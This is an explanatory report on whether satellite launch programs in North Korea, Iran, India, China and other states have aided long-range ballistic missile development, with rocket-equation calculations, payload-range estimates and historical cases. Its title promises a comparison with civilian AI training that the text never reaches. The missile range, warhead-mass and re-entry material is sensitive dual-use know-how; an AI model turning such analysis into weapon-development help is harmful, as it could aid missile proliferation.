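# Space launch vehicles as cover for ballistic missile development, and the comparison with civilian frontier AI training

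## How much of a long-range missile does a satellite launch test?

A satellite launcher is a rocket that puts a payload in orbit, and it shares much of its technology with a missile that can carry a warhead to another continent. North Korea, Iran and several earlier states built such rockets under declared satellite programs, and their rivals had to judge whether the programs were cover for missile work. "Cover" can mean disguise, when a government falsely declares a missile test to be satellite work. It can also mean technical spillover, when real satellite launches teach a missile program something, or hedging, when a government keeps a satellite program partly so that it could build a missile sooner if it decided to.

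An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM, range above 5,500 km) burns its engines for three to five minutes and then coasts for most of half an hour. A satellite launcher completes its task by the time its engines cut off for the last time. The two therefore overlap only between lift-off and the last engine cut-off, after which a missile still has to do a good deal that no satellite launcher does.

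Officials and engineers disagree about how much a missile program gains from the technology it shares with satellite launchers. After an Iranian satellite launch failed in February 2020, Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, called the technologies of satellite launchers and long-range missiles "virtually identical and interchangeable". In RFE/RL's *Is Iran Using Space Launches To Develop Long-Range Missiles?* (2020), Michael Elleman, a former missile engineer and UN weapons inspector, found nothing untrue in the statement but thought Iran was learning very little that a missile program could use. Tracing a launch from liftoff onward resolves much of this disagreement.

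### From the pad to payload release

A satellite launcher and a long-range missile have to meet the same requirements at lift-off, so a missile designer can use the engineering from a launcher's first stage. The engines have to push harder than the whole vehicle weighs, and the tanks and body have to be light enough for the rocket to carry the fuel it needs. A state without a big enough engine can group several smaller ones. The first stage of North Korea's Unha satellite launchers runs on four engines from the Nodong, the country's medium-range missile. The nonproliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis describes the same four-engine arrangement in Iran's Simorgh launcher.

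A satellite launch also tests staging. About two minutes into an Unha flight, the first stage runs out of propellant and separates, and the second has to ignite in near-vacuum. Every ICBM has to do this at least once, and John Schilling, an aerospace engineer, calls it a surprisingly hard problem in 38 North's *Satellites, Warheads and Rockets* (2015). Schilling says North Korean engineers learned from the Unha how to separate stages cleanly, run engines in clusters, build in aluminium alloy instead of steel, and burn high-energy propellants in an upper stage. But he also thought that further flights of the same rocket would add little to a missile of a different design, because engineers could reuse the general idea but not the particular hardware.

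A satellite launch tests only part of a long-range missile's guidance. Both rockets steer by inertial units, which work out position and speed from measured acceleration, and a flight to orbit exercises those units for longer than a missile flight would. But a satellite launch can tolerate much more error. In a 500 km orbit, one extra metre per second at engine cut-off raises the far side of the orbit by less than 4 km. On a 10,000 km missile shot, the same error moves the point of impact by about 6 km. In 38 North's *North Korea Launches Another Large Rocket* (2016), Elleman noted that the satellite North Korea launched that February ended up in an orbit of 501 by 466 km, slightly off the orbit it had forecast, but he still counted the launch as a success in reaching orbit.

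Satellite launchers and long-range missiles need different upper stages. A satellite has to be flying level when it reaches its orbital height, so an engine must still be burning, or must start again, many minutes after lift-off. The rocket can coast upward between burns, but it then needs a separate system to keep the unlit stage pointing the right way. The Unha's designers chose the simpler option of a low-thrust engine that burns continuously. *Trajectory of Satellite Launch vs. ICBM Launch* (Wright, 2012) compares a typical liquid-fuelled ICBM, which burns for 300 seconds, with the Unha-3, which burns for 590. The missile reaches high speed much sooner and then coasts far higher, to more than 1,000 km on a 10,000 km flight.

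Finally, a satellite launcher and a long-range missile must both release their payload without jolting it. Elleman took the tumbling of North Korea's 2016 satellite as a sign that the release mechanism had not worked properly. After release, a satellite stays in orbit, but a warhead must survive its descent through the atmosphere and land near its target, which an ordinary satellite launch does not test.

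### The speed a missile needs

The difference between reaching orbit and reaching another continent comes down to speed and weight, and a short calculation gives the speed. Treat the Earth as a sphere of radius R, about 6,371 km, with no air and no rotation. Let φ be the angle at the Earth's centre between the launch point and the target, which is the range divided by R. After cut-off the warhead follows part of an ellipse with the Earth's centre at one focus. The ellipse that takes the least energy has its other focus halfway along the straight line from launch point to target, and the starting speed for it is

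v² = (μ/R) · 2 sin(φ/2) / (1 + sin(φ/2))

where μ is the gravitational constant multiplied by the Earth's mass, about 398,600 km³/s². For a range of 2,000 km this comes to about 4.1 km/s. For 4,000 km it is 5.4 km/s, and for 10,000 km it is 7.2 km/s. A satellite in a circular orbit at 500 km moves at 7.6 km/s. Schilling's rule of thumb for 38 North agrees well: roughly 16,000 miles per hour, aimed about 20 degrees above the horizon, for an ICBM, against 18,000 miles per hour, level and a little higher up, for a satellite.

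The satellite also has to climb to 500 km. With the climb included, its energy equals that of an object leaving the ground at 8.2 km/s, but gaining height takes only a small part of that energy. *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* gives a rule of thumb that a missile able to carry a payload a distance R can lift the same payload to an altitude of R/2. A missile with a 1,000 km range, which reaches only about 3 km/s, can therefore lift its payload to the height of a 500 km orbit.

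On these figures, a rocket that reaches orbit has more than enough speed to hit almost anything on Earth. It has that speed only with the payload it took to orbit, however, and early satellites are very light. The rocket equation shows what happens when the payload grows. In the form that Niemeyer derives in course notes, with air resistance and gravity included, each stage adds

Δv = c · ln(m₀/m₁) − (loss to drag) − ∫ g sin θ dt

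Here c is the exhaust speed, m₀ the total mass when the stage ignites, m₁ the mass left when it burns out, and θ the angle of climb above the horizontal. Both masses include the payload in every stage. The payload is tiny compared with the tens of tonnes of fuel and metal in the first stage, but it can weigh more than the empty last stage, where an extra few hundred kilograms greatly reduce m₀/m₁.

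### The Unha-3 as a missile

The Unha-3, which put a North Korean satellite in orbit in December 2012, is a good test case because South Korea recovered parts of its first stage from the sea. Markus Schiller and Robert Schmucker, two German rocket analysts, published a reconstruction in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Unha-3*. They estimate a launch mass of about 88 tonnes, while other estimates are 90 tonnes or a little more. The table uses their stage masses, thrusts and burn times to calculate the first term of the rocket equation for three payloads, before subtracting any losses.

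| Payload | First stage (km/s) | Second stage (km/s) | Third stage (km/s) | Total (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kg (a small satellite) | 2.82 | 2.98 | 4.11 | 9.91 |
| 700 kg | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.99 | 8.55 |
| 1,000 kg (a heavy first-generation warhead) | 2.76 | 2.69 | 2.64 | 8.09 |

With a 100 kg payload, the rocket can produce a total velocity change of 9.9 km/s. Reaching orbital speed takes 7.6 km/s, and the other 2.3 km/s goes to climbing, air resistance and steering. A 1,000 kg payload reduces the total by 1.8 km/s, nearly all of it from the third stage. Schiller and Schmucker estimated a range of around 8,000 km with 700 kg, which requires 6.8 km/s after losses and so implies losses of about 1.7 km/s. If the losses stay the same, the rocket that launched the satellite could carry a 1,000 kg warhead about 6,300 km, which is far enough to reach Alaska but well short of California.

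The Unha-3's weak upper-stage engines make its gravity losses larger than they need to be. While a rocket climbs under power at an angle θ above the horizontal, gravity reduces its speed by g sin θ every second. At 30 degrees this is 4.9 metres per second each second, or about 1 km/s over the 200-second burn of the Unha-3's second stage. An engine that burned the same propellant in 110 seconds would lose about half as much. In the German reconstruction, neither upper stage has enough thrust at ignition to support its own weight. The second stage produces 14.5 tonnes of force against a load of more than 16 tonnes, and the third produces 2.9 tonnes against 3.4.

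A satellite launch can tolerate a second stage with low thrust, since by then the rocket is already rising fast and has tipped toward the horizontal, where gravity slows it less. A warhead has to keep climbing at a steeper angle, and it weighs more than a satellite. Elleman, in the 2016 article for 38 North, estimated that the low thrust would shorten a missile's range by roughly 800 km. Schiller and Schmucker thought a better second-stage engine would add 1,000 km or more, and took the choice of engines as clear evidence that the designers had wanted a satellite launcher.

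Early in 2013, Elleman went further in *Prelude to an ICBM?* and left out the third stage, judging it suitable for satellites but not powerful enough to push a moderately sized military payload. Elleman estimated that a missile made from the first two stages might reach 5,000 to 6,000 km, and wrote that North Korea would have to develop a powerful new third stage to threaten the continental United States. In 2016, when Elleman thought that the second stage used an engine from the Scud, a Soviet-designed short-range missile, rather than a Nodong one, the estimate was 4,000 to 6,000 km. Elleman gave no warhead weight with either figure. Removing the third stage from the reconstructed rocket and keeping the losses at 1.7 km/s gives a range of about 5,200 km with a 500 kg warhead and 4,100 km with a 1,000 kg one, so both estimates look reasonable, and the unstated warhead weight could explain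 the width of the later one.

The American physicists Wright and Postol (2009) had earlier arrived at much higher numbers in *A post-launch examination of the Unha-2*. The Unha-2 was the Unha-3's predecessor and looked almost the same from outside. They calculated that it could carry a 1,000 kg warhead 7,000 to 7,500 km with two stages and 10,000 to 10,500 km with three, far enough to reach about half of the lower 48 states.

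The difference lies mostly in the second stage. Wright and Postol took this to be a Soviet R-27, a submarine-launched missile with a light aluminium body and a more energetic propellant than the Scud's, because its dimensions in the launch video matched. Three months earlier, in *An Analysis of North Korea's Unha-2 Launch Vehicle*, Wright (2009) had modelled the same rocket with Scud-level technology in every stage and calculated a range of about 6,000 km with a 1,000 kg payload. Assuming better upper stages added about 4,000 km to the calculated range. Both studies also included the third stage, which Elleman left out, with the caveat that a structure designed for a light satellite might not support a one-tonne warhead.

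Later evidence went against the R-27. An engine that burns nitric acid and kerosene needs an oxidizer tank about 1.8 times the size of its fuel tank, while the ratio for the R-27's propellants is about 1.2. Elleman reported that high-resolution photographs from April 2012 showed second-stage tanks with a ratio of about 1.8. Wright (2012), in *Debris from North Korea's Launcher*, concluded that the first stage was also still Scud-level technology, though with a light aluminium-magnesium body instead of the Scud's steel. He based this on press reports of nitric acid traces in the recovered tank and on the orange flame in the launch video. By 2016 Wright had dropped the R-27. Wright (2016), in *North Korea is Launching a Rocket Soon*, described both large lower stages as Scud-type and judged that the rocket could carry a 1,000 kg warhead to Alaska and possibly Hawaii, but perhaps not to the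 US mainland. With about 500 kg, it could probably reach large parts of the mainland.

Some estimates remained higher than these. South Korea's defence ministry told VOA after the 2012 launch that the Unha-3 could carry a 500 to 600 kg warhead more than 10,000 km. In the 2015 piece, Schilling thought a militarized Unha might carry 800 kg to Washington, DC, about 11,000 km away.

| Estimate | Second stage assumed | Stages used | Warhead | Range |
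|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright, March 2009 (Unha-2) | Nodong engine | 3 | 500 kg | 9,000 km |
| Wright, March 2009 (Unha-2) | Nodong engine | 3 | 1,000 kg | 6,000 km |
| Wright and Postol, June 2009 (Unha-2) | R-27 | 3 | 1,000 kg | 10,000–10,500 km |
| Wright and Postol, June 2009 (Unha-2) | R-27 | 2 | 1,000 kg | 7,000–7,500 km |
| South Korean ministry, in VOA (Unha-3) | not given | not given | 500–600 kg | over 10,000 km |
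| Schiller and Schmucker, 2013 (Unha-3) | Scud-class engine | 3 | 700 kg | about 8,000 km |
| Elleman, 2013 (Unha-3) | modified Nodong | 2 | not given | 5,000–6,000 km |
| Elleman in 38 North, 2016 (Unha-3) | modified Scud | 2 | not given | 4,000–6,000 km |
| Schilling in 38 North, 2015 (Unha-3) | not given | not given | 800 kg | about 11,000 km |

A range estimate means very little without a warhead weight and a number of stages. The highest figure in circulation is a US estimate of 15,000 km for a three-stage version of this rocket, reported without a warhead weight in the National Committee on North Korea's *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*. Competent analysts' estimates can differ by 2,000 km even for the same weight. For the Hwasong-14, which North Korea flew as a missile, Postol, Schiller and Schmucker calculated a range of just under 6,000 km with 500 to 600 kg, while Schilling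 calculated 8,000 km with the same load, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Hwasong-14 ICBM* (2018). Small differences in assumed structural weight and lift-off acceleration produced that gap.

### What a launch to orbit leaves untested

Even if a missile has enough range, its warhead must survive re-entry. A Nodong warhead on a 1,300 km flight returns at about 3.4 km/s and an ICBM warhead at about 7.2 km/s, so each kilogram of the ICBM's re-entry vehicle, the heat-shielded body around the warhead, must shed more than four times as much energy. In 2015 Schilling wrote that North Korea had never shown a re-entry vehicle that could survive even half of ICBM speed. Wright and Postol thought the heat shield problem could be solved, since the materials had existed for more than 40 years, but they expected a crude shield to be a major source of inaccuracy. They put the likely miss distance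 at 10 km or more before counting the shield's effect. An error that size limits the missile's uses, since it matters less against a large city than against a military target.

Engineers can use a satellite launcher to test a re-entry vehicle, and Schilling described two ways to do so for 38 North. They could orbit a capsule with a scientific payload and bring it down under control, or they could hide a re-entry vehicle under the nose cone and shut the third stage down early, so that the "satellite" fell into the Pacific at ICBM speed. The second method would be a missile test disguised as a satellite launch. Schilling doubted that it would stay secret, because someone has to collect the data, and a North Korean ship waiting near the impact point would reveal the test.

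A military rocket also has to be ready when its owner needs it. The Unha launches took between a week and a month of assembly and checks, and the crew could wait for good weather or stop the countdown to fix a fault. A missile crew may have no warning and no choice of weather. Liquid oxygen works well in a satellite launcher, but it boils off, so a missile must be loaded with it shortly before firing. Lewis saw tank proportions on the Simorgh that hinted at liquid oxygen, and he counted this as evidence against the rocket as the basis for an ICBM. The Unha's nitric acid does not boil off in the same way, but it is so corrosive that the rocket cannot stay fuelled for long, according to the National Committee on North Korea. As a missile, the Unha would need hours of preparation on a pad that foreign satellites watch.

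North Korea also could not easily hide the rocket. At more than 90 tonnes, it is too heavy and awkward for a mobile launcher. Elleman thought silos would be little better, because any silo in North Korea would be within 200 km of the coast and vulnerable to a strike before launch. In 2016 Elleman added that ships off the coast might shoot the missile down while its engines were still burning. Even so, Elleman allowed that North Korea might keep one as a weapon for emergency use "in the direst of circumstances", and Schilling thought it could serve as a stopgap until North Korea had something better.

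Satellite launches also don't fully test a rocket's reliability as a missile. Elleman estimated that a proven satellite launcher would still need "a half-dozen or more" flights as a missile, on a weapon's trajectory and with a re-entry vehicle, before being ready for combat. Tytti Erästö of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told RFE/RL that it could take at least a dozen. Both estimates are judgements based on the history of other programs. The Soviet Union flew its first ICBM, the R-7, about two dozen times as a missile before putting it into service. Elleman also found that early long-range missiles in the United States, the Soviet Union, China and France failed more often than they worked over their first ten flights.

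Six flights also provide little statistical evidence of reliability. If a missile works six times out of six, we can be 90 per cent confident only that it works more than about 68 per cent of the time. Twelve successes in a row raise that figure to about 83 per cent. Satellite launches of the same rocket would increase confidence in the engines and staging, which Schilling accepted for an Unha that North Korea kept in silos. They would not increase confidence in the re-entry vehicle or in the ability to fire at short notice.

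The number of missile tests a country needs depends on what it wants from the missile. An air force that plans to destroy particular targets needs to know how many of its missiles will arrive. A government that only wants its enemy to worry about one city might settle for two or three tests, or none. Elleman's half-dozen rule fits the first case better than the second, and a rival who waits for the sixth missile test before taking a threat seriously could be waiting too long.

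### Why solid motors transfer best

Nearly all of the Unha's weaknesses as a weapon come from its liquid-fuelled design, and a launcher with large solid-propellant motors avoids most of them. A solid motor leaves the factory packed with propellant and ready to fire. It can be stored for years and needs no fuelling at the launch site. A moderate-sized solid-propellant rocket is also compact enough to travel on a truck. Solid motors produce high thrust for a short time, so the rocket loses less speed to gravity. A designer cannot easily make a big solid motor burn at low thrust for five minutes, so a solid-propellant satellite launcher has to coast between burns, and its large lower stages work much as a missile's do.

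The difficult manufacturing skills also carry over from solid-fuelled satellite launchers to missiles: casting several tonnes of propellant without cracks or voids, winding a light casing that holds the pressure, and making a nozzle that steers by swivelling in the hot exhaust. Iran Watch's *How the Ghaem-100 Rocket Puts Iran's Space Program on a New Trajectory* says a state could turn a large solid-fuelled launcher into a useful missile more easily than a large liquid-fuelled one. The Ghaem-100, a solid-propellant rocket built for satellite launches by Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, also flies from a mobile launcher, which is of little use for space work but valuable to a missile force.

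Solid motors don't help a country develop a heat shield, improve accuracy or test the rocket as a missile. But they leave less other work to do, and they remove the long preparation on a fixed pad that would have given a rival time to react. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran fired two missiles at the military base on the island of Diego Garcia, about 3,900 km from its coast. Israel's chief of staff described the weapon as a two-stage missile, which Luftlage, in *Beyond Israel*, interprets as either a converted satellite launcher or a new version of an existing liquid-fuelled missile. Neither Iran nor the United States has released the details that would show which it was.

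## Which earlier states turned missiles into satellite rockets, or satellite rockets into missiles?

In a 2018 War on the Rocks article, *No, Iran Does Not Have an ICBM Program*, Elleman and Mark Fitzpatrick, then colleagues at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, wrote that "no country has converted a satellite launcher into a long-range ballistic missile". They added that satellite programs had sometimes helped missile programs but had never been decisive. Tytti Erästo also wrote that no country had made such a conversion, in an article that Small Wars Journal carried. If Iran did fire a converted satellite launcher at Diego Garcia, it did something that Elleman and Fitzpatrick thought no state had ever done.

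The second claim could be false even if the first is true. A state might build a missile around one stage from a satellite launcher. Nobody would call that converting the launcher, but the missile might not have flown without that stage.

### Missiles that became launchers

The Soviet Union began work on the R-7 as an ICBM in 1954 and first flew it in May 1957. That October, engineers launched Sputnik on a modified rocket from the military trials. The R-7 was a poor weapon. Elleman says the Soviet Union deployed no more than six and soon replaced them with more practical missiles. But the rocket was an excellent satellite launcher, and by 2013 its descendants had flown more than 1,800 space missions.

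The United States also turned several missiles into satellite launchers. The Redstone, a short-range missile descended from the German V-2, became the Jupiter-C, which put the first American satellite in orbit on 31 January 1958. The intermediate-range Thor led to the Delta launchers, while the Atlas and Titan ICBMs became launchers under their own names. Speier (2006), in *India’s ICBM*, recalls that someone asked President Kennedy how the Atlas that carried John Glenn into orbit differed from an Atlas aimed at the Soviet Union. Kennedy answered "Attitude", a pun on the term for a rocket's orientation in flight. Speier also lists Britain and France among the countries that developed launchers from missiles.

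Vanguard was the exception because American engineers designed it to launch satellites. It put the world's fourth satellite in orbit in March 1958. Vanguard never became a missile, but in 1958 the US Air Force put a version of its second stage on top of a Thor to test heat shields for ICBM warheads over intercontinental distances.

Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, gives another American example in *India's Missiles* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1989). The Titan "transtage" was an upper stage that could release several satellites into different orbits. According to Milhollin, the United States drew on its experience guiding that stage to develop a similar device for releasing several nuclear warheads.

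Elleman concluded that space launches played little or no role in developing American and Soviet long-range missiles. That seems right for the first ICBMs, which both countries were already building when they launched their first satellites. But his conclusion understates what the missile programs later gained from space launches.

### China's missiles and launchers in tandem

China developed its first two satellite launchers alongside two missiles. It had little need to pretend the rockets were civilian, since it had tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 and wanted missiles to carry such weapons. *China's space development history* (Erickson, 2014) describes missiles as the country's top aerospace priority, ahead of aircraft, and says leaders valued satellites for military reasons too.

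The first pair was China's DF-4 missile and CZ-1 launcher. China began developing the two-stage DF-4 in 1965 to reach the US base on Guam. Schiller explains in *The Great Leap?* (2024) that engineers made the CZ-1 by adding a solid-fuel third stage to a DF-4 prototype. The CZ-1 launched China's first satellite on 24 April 1970, only months after the missile's first flights. But the DF-4 did not enter service until late 1980, after two more rounds of missile tests. The Cultural Revolution and a redesign to bring Moscow within range slowed the work. These delays outweighed any time the satellite launches may have saved.

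The second pair, the DF-5 and the CZ-2, provides better evidence that satellite launches helped missile development. The DF-5, China's first true ICBM, flew in late 1971 and in 1973, then not again until June 1979. During that gap China launched the CZ-2 four times, using DF-5 boosters left over from the early trials. Schiller dates these launches to 1974, 1975, 1976 and 1978, and only the first failed. Elleman thought it reasonable to conclude that the launches had solved at least some of the missile's technical problems.

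The technologies that were new on the DF-5 support this. Schiller mentions engines with 70 tonnes of thrust, a new oxidizer, engines that swivel to steer, and aluminium-copper alloys in the structure. All of these are used before engine cut-off, so a satellite launch tests them about as well as a missile flight does. After missile tests resumed, China deployed the DF-5 in only about two years, compared with more than four for the DF-4 after its trials restarted in 1976.

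But this argument relies on dates and shared hardware, not on testimony from the engineers. The quick deployment may also reflect urgency. Schiller notes that the military received its first DF-5s less than a month after the full-range tests of May 1980 and put them in experimental silos. The satellite launches also did not replace those tests, in which the missile flew 9,300 km over water.

China flew an improved version of its CZ-1 satellite launcher in 1995, 1997 and 2002, reportedly to test re-entry vehicles, which ballistic missiles need but normal satellite launches do not. Missile technology has also continued to move into satellite launchers. Schiller links several launchers from nominally private Chinese companies to military missiles, including LandSpace's Zhuque-1, which first flew in 2018 and probably draws on the intermediate-range DF-26.

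### India's launcher and the Agni missile

India is the clearest case of a state that started with a satellite launcher. Its SLV-3, an 18-tonne rocket with four solid-fuel stages, failed on its first flight in August 1979. On 18 July 1980 it put a 35 kg satellite into an orbit of about 300 by 900 km. A participant recounts that launch in DailyO. On 22 May 1989, India flew the Agni, a two-stage missile whose first stage came from the SLV-3.

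Abdul Kalam, the engineer who led both the SLV-3 and Agni projects, writes in *Wings of Fire* that the Agni's first stage was a solid motor derived from the SLV-3 and that its second stage used the liquid-fuel engines of the Prithvi, a short-range missile. The Prithvi's engine was itself derived from a Soviet air-defence missile of the 1960s. The Agni therefore combined a large motor from the space program with a smaller one from the missile program.

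The solid motor from the satellite launcher supplied roughly half of the first Agni missile's speed. *The Geostrategic Implications of India's Space Program* (Mistry, 2001) gives the missile a weight of 16 tonnes, including nine tonnes for that motor. With a typical exhaust speed of 2.5 km/s, burning nine of the 16 tonnes adds about 2 km/s before losses. The longest flight by this version covered 1,400 km, which requires 3.5 km/s after losses.

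Most flight experience with the motor also came from space launches. India used three of these motors on each ASLV, its next satellite launcher, and six as boosters on each of its much larger Polar Satellite Launch Vehicles (PSLV). Going by Mistry's list of launches, satellite rockets had carried 52 of the motors by October 2001, while Agni missiles had carried five. Getting that much flight experience from a missile program alone would have been very expensive.

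Mistry says that the space agency opposed military uses of the SLV-3 under its early leaders, Vikram Sarabhai and Satish Dhawan. Only about a dozen scientists went with Kalam when he moved to the defence research organisation in 1982, but the two organisations kept working together. When a steering component in the Agni's first stage failed during a countdown on 1 May 1989, a joint team repaired the system at a space agency site in about ten days. The space agency also built the solid second stage of the Agni-2, which first flew in 1999.

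The missile program had to develop its own re-entry vehicle. Kalam credits four government laboratories with making the carbon nose tip in 18 months. He also credits a university group with writing software to simulate flight at 12 times the speed of sound, because India had no wind tunnel that fast. That speed fits a missile of the Agni's range, but an ICBM warhead re-enters the atmosphere at about twice that speed.

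### How much did foreign civilian help contribute?

Milhollin's article argued that the Agni owed much of its technology to countries that thought they were supporting peaceful space research. American help began in 1963, when the United States launched a small research rocket from India. Kalam then spent four months training in the United States and visited the centres where NASA had designed and was flying the Scout, a small solid-fuel satellite launcher. In 1965 the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission asked NASA what it would cost to develop an Indian version. NASA warned that transferring the technology would need State Department approval, but it sent unclassified design reports. Milhollin considered the SLV-3 virtually identical to the Scout, with the same length and number of solid-fuel stages and a similar payload.

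West German help was more extensive, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article. The German aerospace agency tested a model of the SLV-3's first stage in its wind tunnel in 1974 and 1975, trained Indian engineers in composite materials and helped design facilities for testing rockets. From 1976 it also worked with India on guidance, planning a system that would let a payload calculate its own position and speed with a Motorola microprocessor. India chose the same type of processor for its space rockets. Milhollin inferred that the German system had ended up in the Agni, because Indian space reports mentioned no other system.

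Kalam dismissed the German claims, which Milhollin had also made in *The Wall Street Journal*, and wrote that the German agency had immediately denied them. He also ridiculed an American senator's suggestion that everything needed for the Agni came from that early visit to the United States, arguing that the technology did not yet exist there. His reply on guidance is more useful. In June 1984 India's missile laboratory tested its own inertial guidance system on a modified older missile, and Kalam says the Prithvi and the Agni later used similar systems. If so, Milhollin was wrong to assume that guidance could only have come from the space program.

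In *Evolution of Solid Propellant Rockets in India*, Nagappa (2014) stresses that Sarabhai wanted India to develop its own rockets after acquiring some initial technology for small research rockets. Nagappa was a senior engineer in the space program, and India's defence research organisation published the book, so both had reason to emphasise self-reliance. But the book is compatible with most of what Milhollin reported, because Indian engineers could receive training, design reports and wind-tunnel data from abroad and still have to learn how to make the motor themselves. The evidence for foreign help with the first stage is good, while the evidence for German guidance technology in the missile is circumstantial.

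Milhollin went further and claimed that no country had ever paid for long-range rockets just to explore space. On this view, the SLV-3's satellites were little more than instruments for monitoring the rocket. That is hard to accept as a description of India's whole space program, because by the late 1990s the PSLV was putting remote-sensing satellites of about a tonne into orbit, and Mistry says India used its satellites mainly for economic purposes. The program also gave India the largest motor in its first Agni missiles.

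### The warning about a larger missile

Speier, a former US defence official, worried in 2006 that India would repeat the process on a larger scale. The press had reported for years that India was planning an ICBM called Surya, with two solid-fuel stages from the PSLV and a liquid-fuel third stage. Its reported range varied from 5,000 to 20,000 km. In 1999 a junior Indian defence minister said publicly that India was developing the missile, and reportedly lost the post within weeks. Speier also cited a 2001 US intelligence estimate that India could convert the PSLV into an ICBM within a year or two of deciding to.

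Speier's description shows why India might not have wanted this missile. It would have weighed up to 275 tonnes, more than any ICBM in service. India could not have moved it or easily hidden it, so an enemy would have had a strong reason to destroy it on the ground early in a crisis. Speier thought a reported mobile design that combined PSLV and Agni technology made more military sense.

India first tested a missile with a range of more than 5,000 km, the Agni-V, in April 2012, according to a Reuters report carried by the Carnegie Endowment. The Agni-V is a solid-fuel missile from the Agni family and is much smaller than the PSLV. Speier was right that India wanted more range, but he expected it to use the PSLV, which India has never flown as a weapon. Some of the skills may still have carried over, since Nagappa estimates that nearly 3,000 people work on solid-propellant rockets across India's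 space and defence programs.

### Launchers with a suspected missile purpose

Israel's Shavit launcher put its first satellite in orbit in September 1988. Sheldon (2024), in *Ballistic-missile Proliferation and the Rise of Middle Eastern Space Programmes*, says analysts believe the Shavit was developed from the Jericho, a medium-range missile, which would make this another case in which the missile came first. Yet Sheldon also says that Israel, like Iran, has developed longer-range missiles under the guise of satellite launchers. Both could be true if Shavit launches helped Israel build a later, longer-range Jericho, but Sheldon gives no evidence that they did, and Israel says little about its missiles. Israel also uses the Shavit to launch military reconnaissance satellites, so the launcher has an obvious purpose besides missile development.

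South Africa's RSA-3 closely resembled the Shavit, and US officials concluded that Israel had helped with it. South Africa flew the rocket from its southern coast in 1989 and 1990 without putting anything in orbit. It described the project as a satellite launcher, but it had also built six nuclear bombs, which gave it a use for a missile. It dismantled the bombs and then, under American pressure, gave up the rocket. Mistry includes South Africa among the countries that curbed their missile work because of export controls and political and economic pressure. The program ended before it was clear whether it would produce a working missile, a working launcher or both.

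Iraq made a cruder attempt on 5 December 1989, when it launched the Al-Abid, which had a first stage made from a cluster of lengthened Scud missiles and dummy upper stages. Iraq called it a satellite launcher, but at about the same time announced that it had developed missiles with a range of 2,000 km, so the space label did little to reassure anyone. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Iran’s Space Launch* describes the project as a long-range missile program in disguise, "or at least the start of one", and says it came to nothing. The 1991 Gulf War and the UN inspections that followed ended the work before it gave Iraq a longer-range missile.

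The last case involved OTRAG, a private West German firm founded in the mid-1970s that wanted to sell cheap satellite launches using rockets made from bundles of identical, simple tubes. It leased a huge area of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) and made three test flights there in 1977 and 1978. The Soviet Union and some African governments accused West Germany of using the firm to develop missiles, and Zaire closed the site in 1979. OTRAG then moved to Libya, where it flew more test rockets in 1981 before leaving.

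The accusation about West Germany remained unproven, and the rockets never came close to orbit. Libya was a greater concern, because its government wanted missiles and kept some of the equipment. A company can have a genuine commercial purpose while its host country has another use for the technology. But Libya gained little, and Mistry counts it among the countries whose missile development failed.

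### Was a launcher ever decisive?

| Case | Missile | Satellite launcher | Direction of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | R-7, flown May 1957 | Modified R-7, orbit October 1957 | Missile to launcher |
| United States | Redstone, Thor, Atlas, Titan | Jupiter-C (orbit January 1958), Delta, Atlas, Titan | Missile to launcher |
| United States | None | Vanguard, orbit March 1958 | Launcher only, though its second stage helped test ICBM heat shields |
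| China | DF-4, in service 1980 | CZ-1, orbit April 1970 | Missile to launcher, with little visible return |
| China | DF-5, in service 1981 | CZ-2, launched 1974–78 | Both ways |
| India | Agni, flown May 1989 | SLV-3, orbit July 1980 | Launcher to missile (first stage) |
| Israel | Jericho | Shavit, orbit September 1988 | Probably missile to launcher |
| South Africa | None completed | RSA-3, flown 1989–90, no orbit | Abandoned |
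| Iraq | Scud family | Al-Abid, flown December 1989, no orbit | Missile to launcher |
| OTRAG | None | Test rockets, 1977–81, no orbit | No known missile resulted |

India does not refute Elleman and Fitzpatrick on conversion. For the first Agni, it used one of its satellite launcher's four stages and added a second stage and a re-entry vehicle from its missile program. That missile also flew no farther than 1,400 km, while their War on the Rocks article was mainly about missiles with ranges over 3,000 km. Milhollin thought an Agni with a half-ton warhead could reach about 3,500 km, but India never flew the first version that far. No state in these cases put a warhead on a complete satellite launcher and fielded it as a long-range missile.

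The claim that launchers were never decisive is weaker. Elleman's 2013 review covered the Soviet Union, the United States and China, but not India. A launcher could hardly have been decisive in the Soviet Union or the United States, because their missiles came first. We can learn little from their history about a country with a space program but no large missile, like India in the early 1980s. According to Milhollin, the SLV-3's first stage was the only large booster motor India had.

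Elleman also argued that every country needed extensive missile tests, however many satellites it had launched. That is true of the cases Elleman reviewed, but it doesn't show that the launchers were unimportant, because a missile can need both a motor and a test program.

India might have developed a similar motor for the military without a space program. Mistry found that Indian engineers typically took about five years to replace a technology that foreign suppliers refused to sell them, and a whole nine-tonne motor could well have taken longer. So the SLV-3 probably brought the Agni forward by at least several years. It could be called decisive for the missile's timing, but not necessarily for India's ability to build it eventually.

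India also needed fewer missile tests than Elleman's rule of half a dozen suggests. The first version of the Agni flew three times between 1989 and 1994 and failed once. The Agni-2 made its second flight in January 2001, and India said that missile was in its final operational configuration.

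## Did satellite launches give North Korea its intercontinental missiles?

North Korea flew its first ICBM in July 2017, 17 months after it had last put a satellite in orbit. The missile used an engine that no satellite launcher had flown. India also launched satellites before it flew its Agni missile, but the Agni used a motor from India's satellite launcher, the SLV-3. If North Korea's satellite launches helped its ICBM program, they did so mainly through what engineers learned, which is much harder for outsiders to see than a reused motor.

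### The launches from 1998 to 2016

Elleman traces the space program to a 1993 speech in which Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder, called for the country to join the states that launch satellites. In February 1994, US spy satellites spotted two large rocket bodies at a research centre on the edge of Pyongyang. US intelligence agencies named the smaller one Taepodong-1 and expected it to be a two-stage missile made from a Nodong and a Scud. When it flew on 31 August 1998, it also had a third stage and carried a small satellite.

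The Taepodong-1's first two stages worked, but the third failed soon after it separated, and its remains fell into the sea about 1,600 km from the pad. The rocket had crossed Japan, and in the diplomatic row that followed, North Korea agreed to suspend long-range missile tests, which it did until 2006. Elleman thought North Korea had probably built the rocket to learn staging. The satellite is consistent with that, since an attempt to reach orbit also gives practice in staging.

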